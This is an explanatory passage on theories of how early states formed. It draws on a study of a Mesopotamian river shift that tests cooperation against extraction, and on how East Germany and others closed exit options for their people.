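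Farming there depended on river water. Around 2850 BCE, after heavy rain far upstream, the main river broke its banks and took a new course, leaving some settlements 30 to 40 kilometres from water. A farmer beside a river can cut a channel to her own field, but a long canal needs the cooperation of every community along it. States should therefore have formed in the places the river had left if they began as a way to cooperate, but where it still ran if they began as a way to extract wealth, because dry land produced little worth taking.

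Allen and colleagues divided the region into squares of 5 km by 5 km and used archaeological surveys to follow each one from 3900 to 2700 BCE. They compared squares that lost the river with squares whose access to water did not change. Losing the river raised the probability that a square belonged to a state by 14 percentage points, against an average of 6%. These were new states rather than expansions of old ones. The probability that a canal served the square rose by 12 points, and clay tablets recording tribute became twice as common in the nearest city.

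The location of the new states is good evidence against the idea that they formed wherever there was most to take. The tribute is harder to interpret, because people might pay it for a service or under threat. Whoever controls a canal can also cut off a farmer's water, which nobody can do with a river.

People whose river had moved could also follow it or become herders. Robert Allen and colleagues found that states formed only where people lived more densely and had more to gain from working together, and they conclude that joining a state was often less attractive than leaving. Laura Mayoral and Ola Olsson, among others, find that early states were more likely to form where it was hard to run away. Allen himself argued in 1997 that Egypt's rulers could take so much from farmers partly because the farmers had desert on both sides. Heldring (2025) considers the question unresolved in *The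 Origins of Government and the State*, a survey of this research.

Even if the first states were cooperative, they could later become coercive. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Testing two theories of the origin of government* (2023), Heldring explained that people who work together eventually need someone to enforce their agreements. Over time, cities took over this enforcement from kinship groups, and the enforcers gained power over everyone else. Members of a cooperative firm can stop a similar change by voting or leaving, but a state can use the power its people gave it to take away both options.

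### Closing the exits

East Germany shows how far a government may go to stop people from leaving. About 2.7 million people, many of them young and trained, left between 1949 and 1961, out of an initial population of around 19 million. The government responded by building the Berlin Wall in 1961, and the state lasted another 29 years. In September 1989 Hungary let East Germans cross into Austria, and tens of thousands left within weeks. Mass protests followed in East Germany, the Wall opened in November, and the state ceased to exist in October 1990.

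Leaving was so effective partly because West Germany accepted East Germans as citizens. Some medieval towns similarly treated a serf as free after a year and a day inside the walls. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a refuge like this also helps people who never reach it, because employers use less force on workers who have better alternatives.

But the first people to leave can make things worse for the rest if the way out then closes. As workers become scarcer, each remaining one is worth more to the people who control them, who then have more reason to stop others from leaving. This happened to the peasants of central Russia, and the departure of so many East Germans led their government to build the Berlin Wall. A cooperative system that draws people out of a coercive one therefore has to take in many people quickly or help keep the way out open.
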